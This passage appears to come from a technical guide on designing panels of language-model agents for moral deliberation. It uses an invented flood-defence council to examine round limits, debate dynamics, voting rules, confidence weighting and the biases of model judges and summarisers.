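The official can guard against this by requiring the agreement to hold for one more round, which takes four more model calls on the flood panel. A model that just repeats its earlier answers will pass this check easily, so the extra round tests whether an agreement is stable, not whether it rests on good reasons.

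### A cap that decides the verdict

A limit on the number of rounds can also determine which side wins. In this invented continuation of the flood debate, the first three rounds are the same as in the original.

| Round | Consequentialist | Kantian | Care ethicist | Tenants' representative | Result if the debate stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | B | B | No majority |
| 2 | A | B | B | B | B, three to one |
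| 3 | A | B | B | B | B, three to one |
| 4 | C | C | B | B | Tie |
| 5 | C | C | C | B | C, three to one |

In round four, the consequentialist accepts that A has no support and moves to the lottery (C), which protects more people on average than B. The Kantian, who preferred the lottery from the start, returns to it now that it has another supporter. The care ethicist joins them in round five, persuaded that neither district should feel abandoned. The council therefore chooses B if the limit is three rounds and C if it is five.

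A rule that stops the debate when nobody changes sides wouldn't have helped. Nobody changed sides in round three, so the rule would have ended the debate before the next change, when the consequentialist gave up its first choice.

The choice between three rounds and five is mostly arbitrary, since nothing about the two districts makes one more appropriate than the other. But a minimum can be justified, because agents in a synchronous debate can't answer an objection until the round after someone raises it. Stopping after two rounds would leave every reply unanswered.

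The official can check the effect of the limit by running the debate for longer than planned and recording the votes after each round. If the agents don't know the limit, a five-round debate also gives the results for every shorter limit, so the official doesn't need to run those debates separately. This doesn't work if the prompt announces the last round, since Bandaru and colleagues found that an announced closing statement changed what agents said. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's Disneyland debate, Gemini joined the other two models only in round four. A three-round limit would have left the majority verdict unchanged but recorded the debate as a disagreement.

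### Debate as a martingale

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that debate does not, on average, move agents towards better or worse verdicts, which weakens the case for running more rounds. They show that debate can be modelled as a martingale, a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where the gambler may win or lose each round but can't expect to be richer or poorer after the next one.

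In their model, each agent has a belief about how likely each answer is. It draws its answer at random from that belief, reads the other agents' answers, and counts them as evidence. A simplified version for the flood panel looks only at B. An agent's belief in B after one round is

new belief = (s × p + k)/(s + n)

where p is its old belief, s is how many answers that old belief counts for, n is the number of answers it reads, and k is how many of those are B. Suppose all four agents start with a belief of 0.5, s is 4, and each agent reads all four answers, including its own. If three of the four answers are B, every agent's belief rises to 5/8, or 0.625. If only one is B, it falls to 3/8, or 0.375. Those two results are equally likely, as are four Bs and none, so the expected belief is still 0.5.

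If the agents start with different beliefs, each can expect to move towards the others, but the panel's average belief has no expected change. This depends on several assumptions:

- Each agent's answer is a random draw from its belief.
- An agent counts answers and doesn't weigh the arguments that come with them.
- Every agent reads the same answers and gives them the same weight.
- Nothing else, such as a leaning in the base model, pulls the agents towards one answer.

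A martingale can still end in complete agreement. In an extreme version, each agent in each round copies the last answer of a randomly chosen panel member, possibly itself. Eventually all four give the same answer, which can then no longer change. Because the expected share of B stays constant, the probability that everyone ends at B equals B's share of the first-round votes. The flood panel began with two votes for B and one each for A and C. Requiring such agents to reach consensus would therefore produce B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each, whereas counting the first-round votes would always put B ahead.

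The second assumption is the most open to doubt, because real agents read the arguments. The evidence from factual questions is mixed. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, individual agents became more accurate after reading one another's reasons, which a strict martingale wouldn't predict. But the majority vote, which is what most panels return, didn't improve. The last assumption fails wherever a base model pulls its agents towards its default view, as in Brockers and colleagues' discussions.

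On a moral question, the martingale is most useful as a baseline. The official could run the flood panel many times and compare B's average share of the votes in the first and last rounds. If the two are about equal, the discussion didn't consistently move votes towards or away from B, and a longer debate would mainly add expense and random variation. If B's share rises consistently, the cause could be a better argument or the model's leaning, and without an answer key the official can't tell which from the rise alone.

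### Groups that accept more harm

Keshmirian and colleagues found that discussion shifted moral ratings in a consistent direction. They compared the ratings of a model answering alone with those of two or three copies of it in discussion. The instructions gave the goal as a group consensus on how acceptable an action was, but also told each agent to change its opinion only if the arguments warranted it. After six rounds, each agent gave a rating that the others wouldn't see.

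The dilemmas were about whether it was acceptable to harm one person to help more people. Some were personal, with direct physical harm, and others were impersonal. In one pair from the study's conference poster, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease. In the personal version the doctor considers poisoning the patient, and in the impersonal one, pressing a hospital override that will kill the patient.

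The models rated personal harm as more acceptable in groups than alone, by 0.594 on the logit scale. That multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by exp(0.594), or 1.81. If a model answering alone has a 30% chance of giving a rating of 5 or more, its chance in a group is about 44%. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas didn't change significantly. Pairs and groups of three didn't differ significantly from each other.

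The size of the shift depended on the model. The last column applies each estimate to the same 30% starting point.

| Model | Shift in groups (logit scale) | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (significant only in groups of three) | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 46% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 49% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 69% |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. The model working alone answered once, while the agents in groups reconsidered for six rounds, read much more text and had consensus as their goal. Models change many answers when they reconsider without peers, so the extra rounds could account for part of the shift. The poster describes a control in which a single model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning, but gives no result for it. A full test would also need groups that weren't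 told to agree.

Human groups show a similar shift, though apparently for a different reason. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an experiment by Rokosz and colleagues that separated three possible causes: more weight on consequences, less weight on moral rules, and less reluctance to act. Only the first explained the change in human groups. Some model groups became less sensitive to rules, while others became more impartial between people.

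The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the shift. The preprint's text reports that groups gave more support to impartial concern for everyone, but its separate estimates for each model show a fall in five of the six, three of them significant. Reversing the signs would fix this mismatch but create another problem, because five models would then have become less willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. The descriptions of individual models also changed between versions. The preprint describes GPT-4.1 as a rule-follower that makes exceptions when the benefits are large, while the poster describes it as an impartial utilitarian.

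The makeup of the group can reverse the direction in which ratings shift during discussion. According to the poster, ratings rose by 0.29 in pairs of agents running on the same model but fell by 0.30 in pairs running on different models. Pairs that combined models of different sizes rose by 1.40. The researchers also told some agents to reason as deontologists or as utilitarians. Two deontologists paired together moved 0.377 towards the utilitarian answer from the first round, while a deontologist paired with a utilitarian moved 0.323 away from it.

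The baseline for these last figures is the group's own first round, so a difference between the solo and group prompts can't explain them, though repeated reconsideration still could. They also fit poorly with a martingale, since both kinds of pair moved in a consistent direction.

These results don't predict a move towards A for the flood panel, so the official has to measure the panel's own drift. The panel includes both a consequentialist and a Kantian, and choosing which district to protect is closer to an impersonal dilemma than to pushing or poisoning someone.

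### Instructions to agree or to win

A designer can pressure agents to agree by changing the stated goal of the debate, without changing the stopping rule. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested this on the 1,000 everyday dilemmas, with two agents answering simultaneously. In their usual prompt, they told the agents that agreement was desirable but that the correct verdict was the first priority, and warned them not to switch to an incorrect verdict just to agree. In one alternative, they made agreement and correctness equally important. In another, they told each agent that its first priority was to convince its opponent.

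| Pair | No agreement, usual goal | Agreement equally important | Convincing the opponent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

When agreement counted equally, all three models changed their verdicts more often. GPT-4.1's rate rose most, though the model remained the least flexible. Failures to agree fell by a third between Claude and GPT, and by more than half between GPT and Gemini. With 1,000 debates per pair, neither fall is likely to be due to chance. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that agreement didn't rise along with these changes, but their figures support that only for Claude and Gemini, where failures to agree rose slightly. That increase could easily be due to chance, or it may have happened because two flexible agents,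 each trying to accommodate the other, sometimes swap positions and still disagree.

Telling agents to win had the opposite effect. They changed their verdicts less often, and more debates in every pair ended without agreement.

Models changed their verdicts just as often when the goals were removed from the prompt entirely. This doesn't show that a prompt without goals is neutral, because the agents still read in the rest of the prompt that they would determine the answer "together" and that agreeing would end the debate.

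These agents had no personas. Many persona prompts contain a goal. "Defend the tenants' interests" is close to an instruction to win, while a moderator's prompt to "find common ground" is an instruction to agree. If the official gives one agent the first kind of prompt and another agent the second, the second agent will probably concede more often, for reasons unrelated to the strength of its moral view. Every agent should therefore get the same goal in the same words.

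### Requiring consensus or reporting dissent

The best argument for requiring consensus is that it makes a majority answer the minority's objections. Under majority rule, the three agents who favour B can ignore the consequentialist after round two. If they need its vote, they have to explain why 500 more people in the other district shouldn't settle the matter, or find an arrangement it can accept. A council may also find it easier to defend a recommendation that four different moral views support.

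Some evidence suggests that agents who come to agree on a verdict also come to rely on more similar values. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model identify up to five values behind each verdict, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured overlap as the number of values two agents shared divided by the number that either had used. In debates between GPT and Gemini that moved from disagreement to agreement, this overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.42. In debates that never reached agreement, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.27. The other pairs of models showed the same pattern.

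But the agents may have changed their verdicts first and their reasons afterwards. An agent that switches to blaming nobody has to justify that verdict, and will naturally cite the same values as an agent that already held it. The overlap would rise whether an argument persuaded the agent or it just gave in.

A consensus requirement also gives the most influence to the agent that changes its verdict least often. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's synchronous debates, GPT almost never changed its verdict against Gemini, so when the two went from disagreement to agreement, it was nearly always Gemini that had switched. On the flood panel, a unanimity rule would give the same advantage to whichever moral view the official had assigned to the model least likely to change its verdict.

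Pressure to agree can hide disagreement as well as resolve it. When Baltaji and colleagues had agents discuss international relations, the agents often gave a different answer in private afterwards than they had in public. Agents that voted unanimously on the flood barrier in public might likewise disagree in a private ballot.

Reporting dissent avoids these problems, but the setup can produce a dissenting vote as easily as a unanimous one. A consequentialist agent whose persona file forbids appeals to fairness may be unable to join the majority, whatever the others say. Its vote for A is then a result of the official's strict prompt. Dissent is informative when the agent could have changed its vote, and when it raises an objection that the others failed to answer.

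For a moral panel, reporting dissent is still the better default. A panel that is free to disagree can still agree, and its agreement means more because nobody demanded it. The official can fix the number of rounds in advance, tell the agents that they don't need to agree, and then ask each one privately which option it would choose and whether it could accept the option with the most support. If the consequentialist still chose A, a simple vote would show three to one whether it could accept B or rejected B as a serious wrong to the eastern district.

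## How votes are turned into a verdict

When three of four agents back the same option, nearly every counting rule gives the same verdict. The verdict can depend on the rule if the panel is more divided.

### Nine ballots and three winners

Suppose the official enlarges the flood panel to nine agents and asks each to rank three options: protecting the larger district (A), protecting the poorer district (B) and drawing lots (C).

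| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

The verdict depends on the aggregation rule:

| Rule | Count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the most first choices wins | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Instant runoff: drop the option with the fewest first choices, pass its ballots to their next choice, repeat | B drops out, then C 5, A 4 | C |
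| Borda: two points for first place, one for second | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
| Pairwise majority: the winner must beat every other option one to one | B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 | B |
| Two-thirds: the winner needs six first choices | A has the most, with 4 | None |

A gets the most first-choice votes even though five of the nine agents rank it last. No agent ranks B last, but only two rank it first. Plurality suits a council that cares most about first choices. To avoid a widely disliked option, a council needs a rule that also counts the lower ranks. The two-thirds rule may reflect a split panel most accurately, but without a verdict there is usually no barrier, so the rule favours leaving things as they are.

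Borda can also give odd results. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five voters rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Borda picks red by seven points to six, although a majority ranks blue first. Without green, blue would win. Pairwise majority avoids this problem but returns no winner if the votes form a cycle. No rule is free of such faults. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) cites Kenneth Arrow's proof that any deterministic rule that always respects unanimous preferences and never lets a third option affect the order of two others must follow one voter.

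In approval voting, each agent names every option it finds acceptable. If all nine agents approve their top two, B wins with nine approvals. But if A's four supporters approve only A, then B and C tie at five. A persona prompt that makes an agent stricter can therefore change the result without changing the agent's ranking.

### Experiments with different rules

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 multi-agent systems. One agent made the decision in 23 of them, and 13 used plurality or a variant such as consensus. One maximised externally set scores, and the other 15 had no collective decision or didn't specify one.

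The researchers then compared six voting rules, including plurality, instant runoff and Borda, on the same ballots. In each test, ten agents running on the same base model ranked the answers to factual multiple-choice questions, without personas or discussion. For each of eight models on each of three benchmarks, the six rules' accuracies were within 2.3 percentage points of each other.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the winner changed. The difference in accuracy gives only a minimum, because two rules can pick different wrong answers or each be right where the other is wrong. The largest difference, 2.3 points, amounted to six questions, because Llama 3 8B produced ten valid rankings on only 261 of 1,400 questions. Copies of one model with nearly identical instructions will often submit similar ballots, so changing the rule has little effect. The rule may matter more on a moral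 panel, where the personas are supposed to disagree.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) used political questions instead. In each trial, GPT-5 mini played 100 personas, who ranked 100 statements on an issue without debating. Each voting rule then chose a winner from a sample of 20 personas and 20 statements.

The researchers judged each winner by whether a group of voters could block it. A group can block an option if all its members prefer every option in some set to it, and that set's share of the options is larger than the share of voters outside the group. In the nine-agent example, four agents prefer both A and B to C. They can block C because A and B make up 2/3 of the options, which is more than the 5/9 of agents outside the group. The five agents who rank A last can block A, but no group can block B.

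By this standard, a veto-based rule did best, followed by Borda, Schulze (a pairwise method), instant runoff and plurality. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. The veto-based rule was expected to come first because it was designed to meet this standard. Plurality may have done badly partly because 20 voters had 20 statements to choose from, so a statement could win with only a few first-choice votes.

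Two other studies had agents fill in new ballots for each format, so chance or the wording of the instructions may explain some of the differences between formats. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), 77 agents representing Chicago communities voted on transport policies. The paper describes Policy 19 as the favourite in all three voting formats, yet Policy 10 won the instant runoff. The paper still reports strong consistency, because the same few policies did well each time.

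In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had four agents with different teaching roles vote on the best reply to a simulated student. The agent that encouraged students to reflect on their own thinking won 48% of the time when agents divided 25 points among the replies, but only 19% when they ranked them. Under approval voting, 14% of final votes needed a tie-break procedure, which used a fixed order of roles as a last resort. On a moral panel, such an order would decide the closest cases in favor of whichever view the designer had listed first.

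None of these experiments shows how often changing the voting rule changes the verdict on a fixed set of moral ballots. The official can check this for the flood panel by recounting the existing rankings under each rule, which requires no extra model calls.

A recount is informative only if the agents' rankings are stable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, without personas, which of two moral violations was worse. The models' more likely choices fitted a single ranking in 60% of the 60 sets of comparisons. In only 13% of sets did they fit one with a probability of at least 90% for the preferred choice in every pair. Reversing the order of the two violations in each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases.

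Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The models answered without reasoning first, and a detailed persona might make an agent steadier. The official should still collect each agent's ranking more than once, with the options in a different order each time, before worrying about whether to use Borda or instant runoff.

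### Averaging moral ratings

Ratings can show how strongly an agent prefers an option, which rankings can't. But averaging them treats a point as meaning the same on every agent's scale. Suppose the consequentialist rates A at 8 and B at 6, while the Kantian rates A at 4 and B at 5. A wins with an average of 6 to B's 5.5. If the Kantian still prefers B but uses more of the scale, rating A at 2 instead of 4, A's average falls to 5 and B wins.

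This is hard to fix because moral theories don't share a unit. A consequentialist might compare options by the number of deaths they prevent, while a Kantian might only separate permitted acts from forbidden ones. Neither theory includes a way to weigh deaths against broken duties. If the designer doesn't choose one, the base model effectively does when it generates the ratings.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* proposes that when nobody knows how the theories' scales compare, a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the size of its numbers. It calls this principle Proportional Say and uses it to argue for voting. A designer could also rescale the ratings so that every agent's have the same spread, but then an agent with a mild preference would have as much influence as one that considers an option a grave wrong.

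The choice between the mean and the median can also decide the verdict. Suppose five agents all rate A at 6, and four of them rate B at 7 while the fifth rates it at 0. The mean favours A by 6 to 5.6, and the median favours B by 7 to 6. The median limits the effect of the fifth agent's 0 if it came from a badly written prompt, but if that agent represents people who would lose their homes, the median ignores how much they stand to lose.

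In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four models rate everyday dilemmas from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable) under each of five moral theories. To test simple averaging, they added a simulated rater that answered 0 or 1 at random. The averaged verdict matched the random rater more closely than it matched any of the models.

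If the four models' average is m and the random rating is r, the new average is

(4m + r)/5

With a cut-off of 0.5, the random rater decides the verdict whenever m is between 0.375 and 0.625, where cautious ratings often fall.

Yuan and colleagues avoided this with a method that estimates each rater's reliability from how well its scores fit the group's and gives less weight to less reliable raters. That is reasonable when several models rate a case under the same theory, as they did in this study. If every agent holds a different theory, the method could give an agent less weight only because it disagrees with the others.

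### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

A panel can also vote on the reasons for a decision and derive the verdict from those votes. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes how this can give the opposite result from a vote on the decision itself, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three agents agree that the council should protect the poorer district if and only if two claims are true: a flood would harm each harbour resident more than each eastern resident, and this greater harm outweighs the larger number of people in the east.

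| Agent | Greater harm per person? | Does it outweigh numbers? | Protect the poorer district? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Yes | No | No |
| Kantian | No | Yes | No |
| Care ethicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The agents would protect the poorer district if they voted on the reasons, but not if they voted on the conclusion. Each agent's views are consistent, but the three majority positions together are contradictory. If each agent accepted or rejected each reason at random, this would happen in 6 of 64 possible combinations, or 9.4% of the time.

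List and Pettit proved that no procedure, including majority voting, can always turn consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it treats all members alike and decides every claim in the same way.

If the council votes on each reason separately and derives its verdict from the results, it has a coherent explanation for the verdict, but it can reach one that nobody supports. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each employee rejects a different one of the three conditions for doing so and therefore opposes the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each condition, so voting on the conditions would approve the sacrifice.

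Voting on reasons also gives the designer more control, because the designer has to decide which claims count as reasons and how to divide them. A language-model agent might accept both claims and still reject the conclusion, so the official should check each agent's answers for consistency before combining them.

### Weighting votes by confidence or credence

A designer might give more weight to agents that are more certain. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a rule that averages the probabilities agents assign to each answer. If three agents give B a 55% chance of being right and the consequentialist gives it 5%, B's average is 42.5%, so A wins even though three of the four agents favour B. A persona prompt that tells the consequentialist to sound certain could alone cause this.

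On factual questions, a designer can check whether a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which weighting votes by confidence, adjusted for the models' general overconfidence, worked slightly better than using the reported confidence or ignoring confidence.

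That check isn't possible on moral questions, and a model can be very consistent on questions that divide people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating each choice 60 times. Between 0.2 and 6.2% of a model's answers went against its majority choice, compared with 17.3% of answers from a group of people. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they had that option. Repeated runs sample one model rather than a population, so their consistency is weak evidence of how contested a question is.

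The official can check whether an agent's reported confidence predicts its behaviour. If the agent reports 90% confidence but changes its verdict in a third of reruns, its confidence shouldn't affect the count. The official can also move the persona to another base model to see whether the confidence comes from the persona or the model, and can present a strong objection to see whether the agent's confidence falls. Confidence that passes these checks is more meaningful, but it doesn't show that the verdict is morally right.

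Credence in a theory is a different matter. An agent may be 99% sure that consequentialism favours A, but that doesn't tell the official how likely consequentialism is to be true. The usual way to use credences is to multiply each theory's rating of an option by the credence in that theory and add up the results:

expected choiceworthiness = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ

where c is the credence in a theory and r is its rating of the option. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) built an early system on this formula and found that it fitted commonsense morality better than a single model did. However, its human evaluation used at most 16 pairs of sentences and didn't cover moral dilemmas.

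The formula assumes that theories score options on comparable scales, so an unlikely theory that uses very large numbers can decide the verdict. If theories with a combined credence of 98% favour A by 10 points, they contribute 9.8 points to A. A single theory with 2% credence that favours B by 1,000 points contributes 20 points to B, so B wins.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that when credences change with context, the formula can choose an option that is worse under every theory. Suppose A scores 10 and B scores 9 under one theory, while A scores 4 and B scores 3 under another. If the official gives the first theory 10% credence when assessing A but 90% when assessing B, B wins by 8.4 to 4.6. Using the same credences for every option prevents this.

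### One announced rule or every ballot

With the nine ballots above, an official who chose the rule after the vote could recommend any of the three options. Announcing one rule in advance prevents this and gives the council a single answer. The announcement should also cover ties and what happens if no option qualifies. Choosing a rule means deciding what kind of support matters, which is easier to do fairly before anyone knows which option will benefit.

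One objection is that no single rule suits every vote. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) splits an election's ballots and picks the rule whose results differ least between the parts. In 21 of 25 city elections, at least one rule produced no disagreement between the parts, but it wasn't the same rule each time. An official could announce this procedure instead of a particular rule. However, nine ballots are too few to split usefully, so the official would need ballots from repeated debates. A rule that gives consistent results also isn't necessarily fair.

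Publishing every ballot lets the council see how much the verdict depends on the voting rule. Announcing only that A won by plurality would hide that five of the nine agents ranked it last. But anyone who dislikes the verdict can also use the ballots to look for a rule that reverses it. Announcing the official rule first makes this less of a problem, because a critic then has to explain why another rule would have been better.

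The official can tell the council the voting rule without telling the agents. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether models misreport their preferences when they know the rule and the other ballots. In the nine-agent example, B's two supporters could defeat A under plurality by ranking C first. If they did, their published ballots would reflect tactics instead of their moral views, and a recount under another rule would be misleading.

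## Models that judge, moderate and summarise

The agents' votes decide the flood debate, but the council reads a one-page summary written by a model outside the panel. In other systems, models outside the panel pick the winner, moderate the discussion or code the transcripts for research. A list of the panel's moral views leaves these models out, although each can affect the verdict or how people understand it.

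### Four roles without a seat

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Where the model's own values can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The question and the transcript, or two competing texts | A winner, a tie or a score for each side | Its view of the question, and its taste in arguments and writing |
| Moderator | The speeches or ratings so far | The next speaker, or the end of the debate | What it accepts as agreement, and which points it thinks need an answer |
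| Summariser | The transcript and the votes | A page for readers | Which arguments it includes, and how it describes dissent |
| Classifier | A speech or a whole transcript | Labels, such as the values behind a speech | How it reads ambiguous passages |

Liu and colleagues staged debates about blame between personas. A moderator tracked the two agents' ratings and ended the debate once the ratings were similar. A model's values can hardly affect that task, since ordinary code can compare two numbers. A moderator that reads speeches has more discretion. If the care ethicist says it could live with a lottery, the moderator has to decide whether that counts as agreement. A moderator that also picks the next speaker controls the speaking order, which can change the verdict.

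In ADEPT, Zohny has a summariser write one page after the ballot. Its assignment is to be "neutral", but that doesn't guarantee a balanced page. On the flood panel, it could truthfully write either "three of four perspectives support protecting the poorer district" or "the panel had no majority until the Kantian changed its vote", but the first makes the recommendation sound safer. To limit this discretion, the official could use ordinary code to insert the votes from each round and the dissenter's final speech, and have the model write only the rest of the page.

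A classifier usually runs after the debate, so it affects the research findings but not the verdict. Liu and colleagues used a model to rate each speech for appeals to authority, emotion and logic, and concluded from its ratings that appeals to authority and emotion declined as debates went on. Zohny had Gemini 2.5 Pro list the arguments and principles in ADEPT's transcripts, and a human then checked and refined the analysis. A person checking a model's list can easily correct a wrong entry but may not notice a missing argument.

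### Biases in comparing two texts

Most tests of model judges use general questions, not moral ones. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers that deserved a tie and calculated

bias = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the target − share in which it prefers the other answer

The target might be the first answer, the longer one, or the one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. If a judge prefers the longer answer in 60% of pairs, prefers the shorter one in 16%, and calls the rest ties, its length bias is 0.44.

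| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

In the length test, one answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the other. The test used 50 pairs, so GPT-4o's figure amounts to a net difference of two pairs. In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and each of the five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

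The formatting bias was larger and didn't match human preferences. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time. If the flood panel's consequentialist writes in bullet points and its care ethicist writes in paragraphs, a judge may favour the consequentialist because of the layout. The official can prevent most of this by giving every agent the same word limit and removing the formatting before the judge reads the speeches.

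Soumik found almost no preference for the first or second answer, with a bias of at most 0.04 in every model. But this test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie, so it is weak evidence of how judges treat two different arguments of similar strength. Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu in which eight of nine judges tended to choose answer A every time on comparison tasks.

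Speaking second can also help a debater. In 2025, Carro and colleagues ran debates between models, mostly on moral questions. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second debater in five of six match-ups, each with 290 debates. This may be due to the format rather than a bias in how the judge reads, since the second debater can answer every argument and its own last speech goes unanswered.

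The evidence that judges favour their own model family is more mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges on tasks with images and text, found that judges scoring answers from three models tended to favour their own. However, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may rate its own text higher because that text is better. When Soumik's judges compared 50 pairs of answers from Gemini and Claude, they didn't consistently prefer answers from their own family.

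On a same-model panel, this bias can't favour one debater over another, because every speech comes from the same model. On a mixed panel, it could help whichever moral view the judge's model argues for. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of such systems, relays a suggestion to run all agents on one model or each on a different one. The official could also choose a judge from a family that none of the debaters uses. The names of the debaters' models should be hidden from the judge, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text with its author biases judges both for and against it.

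A debate transcript contains other cues that could mislead a judge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes tests for the influence of majority opinion, positive tone and invented citations. The judge of the flood debate would see that three agents support the poorer district (B), which might sway it whatever their reasons. An agent like ADEPT's legal arbiter could gain an advantage by citing authorities, even invented ones.

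### Judges on questions that divide people

These tests don't show what a judge does when people disagree about the answer itself. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected ten sets of questions without a consensus answer, two of them about moral dilemmas. They tested five models in four tasks:

- **Answering directly:** the model agreed, disagreed or called the question debatable.
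- **Comparing two texts:** it read a short case for each side and chose the better one or a tie.
- **Scoring each text alone:** it gave each case a score from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as a tie.
- **Judging a debate:** two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or called a tie.

The table gives the share of neutral results on 43 moral dilemmas. In each of these, no more than 70% of human annotators had chosen the same answer.

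| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two texts | Scoring each text alone | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 38.8% | 34.1% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.5% | 3.1% | 59.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 0.8% | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 3.1% | 31.8% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.1% | 14.0% | 20.9% | 18.6% |

On one moral dataset, all five models took sides more often when judging a debate than when answering directly. On the other, a set of 100 everyday conflicts from Reddit, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral in 79% of its direct answers but called only 3.5% of debates a tie. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on the Reddit set, as its neutral results rose from 45% when answering directly to 60% when judging debates.

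Part of the drop comes from a change in the question, from whether both sides of a dilemma have a reasonable case ("debatable") to whether two particular essays are equally good (a tie). A judge can consistently regard a dilemma as debatable and still find one essay better argued. The judges were also instructed to consider qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and depth. The results therefore don't prove that the models changed their moral views, but they show that a judge's choice of a clear winner is poor evidence that the question has a clear answer. A council that reads only the winner won't learn that the same model would have called the question debatable.

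The answer options in a prompt also affect how neutral a model appears. In early trials, GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt didn't include a neutral option. A judge of the flood debate should therefore be able to declare a tie.

When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the debaters with other models, each judge declared ties about as often as before. They conclude that a judge keeps its initial stance whoever is debating. But a judge could declare ties just as often while picking different winners in the other debates, so this result alone can't establish their conclusion.

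Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates provide more direct evidence. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models arguing each side. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same answer. A judge that flipped a coin would average about 58%. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. The favoured answer may also have been easier to defend, especially since the researchers kept only questions on which every debater's view was stable.

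To help tell these explanations apart, the official can ask the judge for its own answer several times before showing it the debate. If the judge already prefers B, a verdict for B adds little evidence that the panel argued well. Radharapu and colleagues report that judges often used utilitarian reasoning on moral dilemmas, such as favouring the option that saves more lives. Such a judge might choose the larger district (A) even though three of the four agents voted for B.

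### What a classifier's agreement score shows

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier to identify the values behind verdicts, choosing up to five from a list of 48. They checked its choices against those of other coders using the Jaccard index (J), which they also used to measure the overlap between two agents' values. The index divides the number of shared values by the number of distinct values across the two lists.

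Suppose the classifier finds dignity, fairness, protection from harm, empathy and the public good in one of the Kantian's speeches. A human coder also finds the first three, but lists property rights and personal responsibility instead of the other two. The two lists share three of seven distinct values, so J is 3/7, or 0.43. If they shared four, there would be six distinct values and J would be 4/6, or 0.67.

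| What the index compares | Average J |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a second run of itself | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a human coder | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Kimi K2.5, a model from another company | 0.53 |
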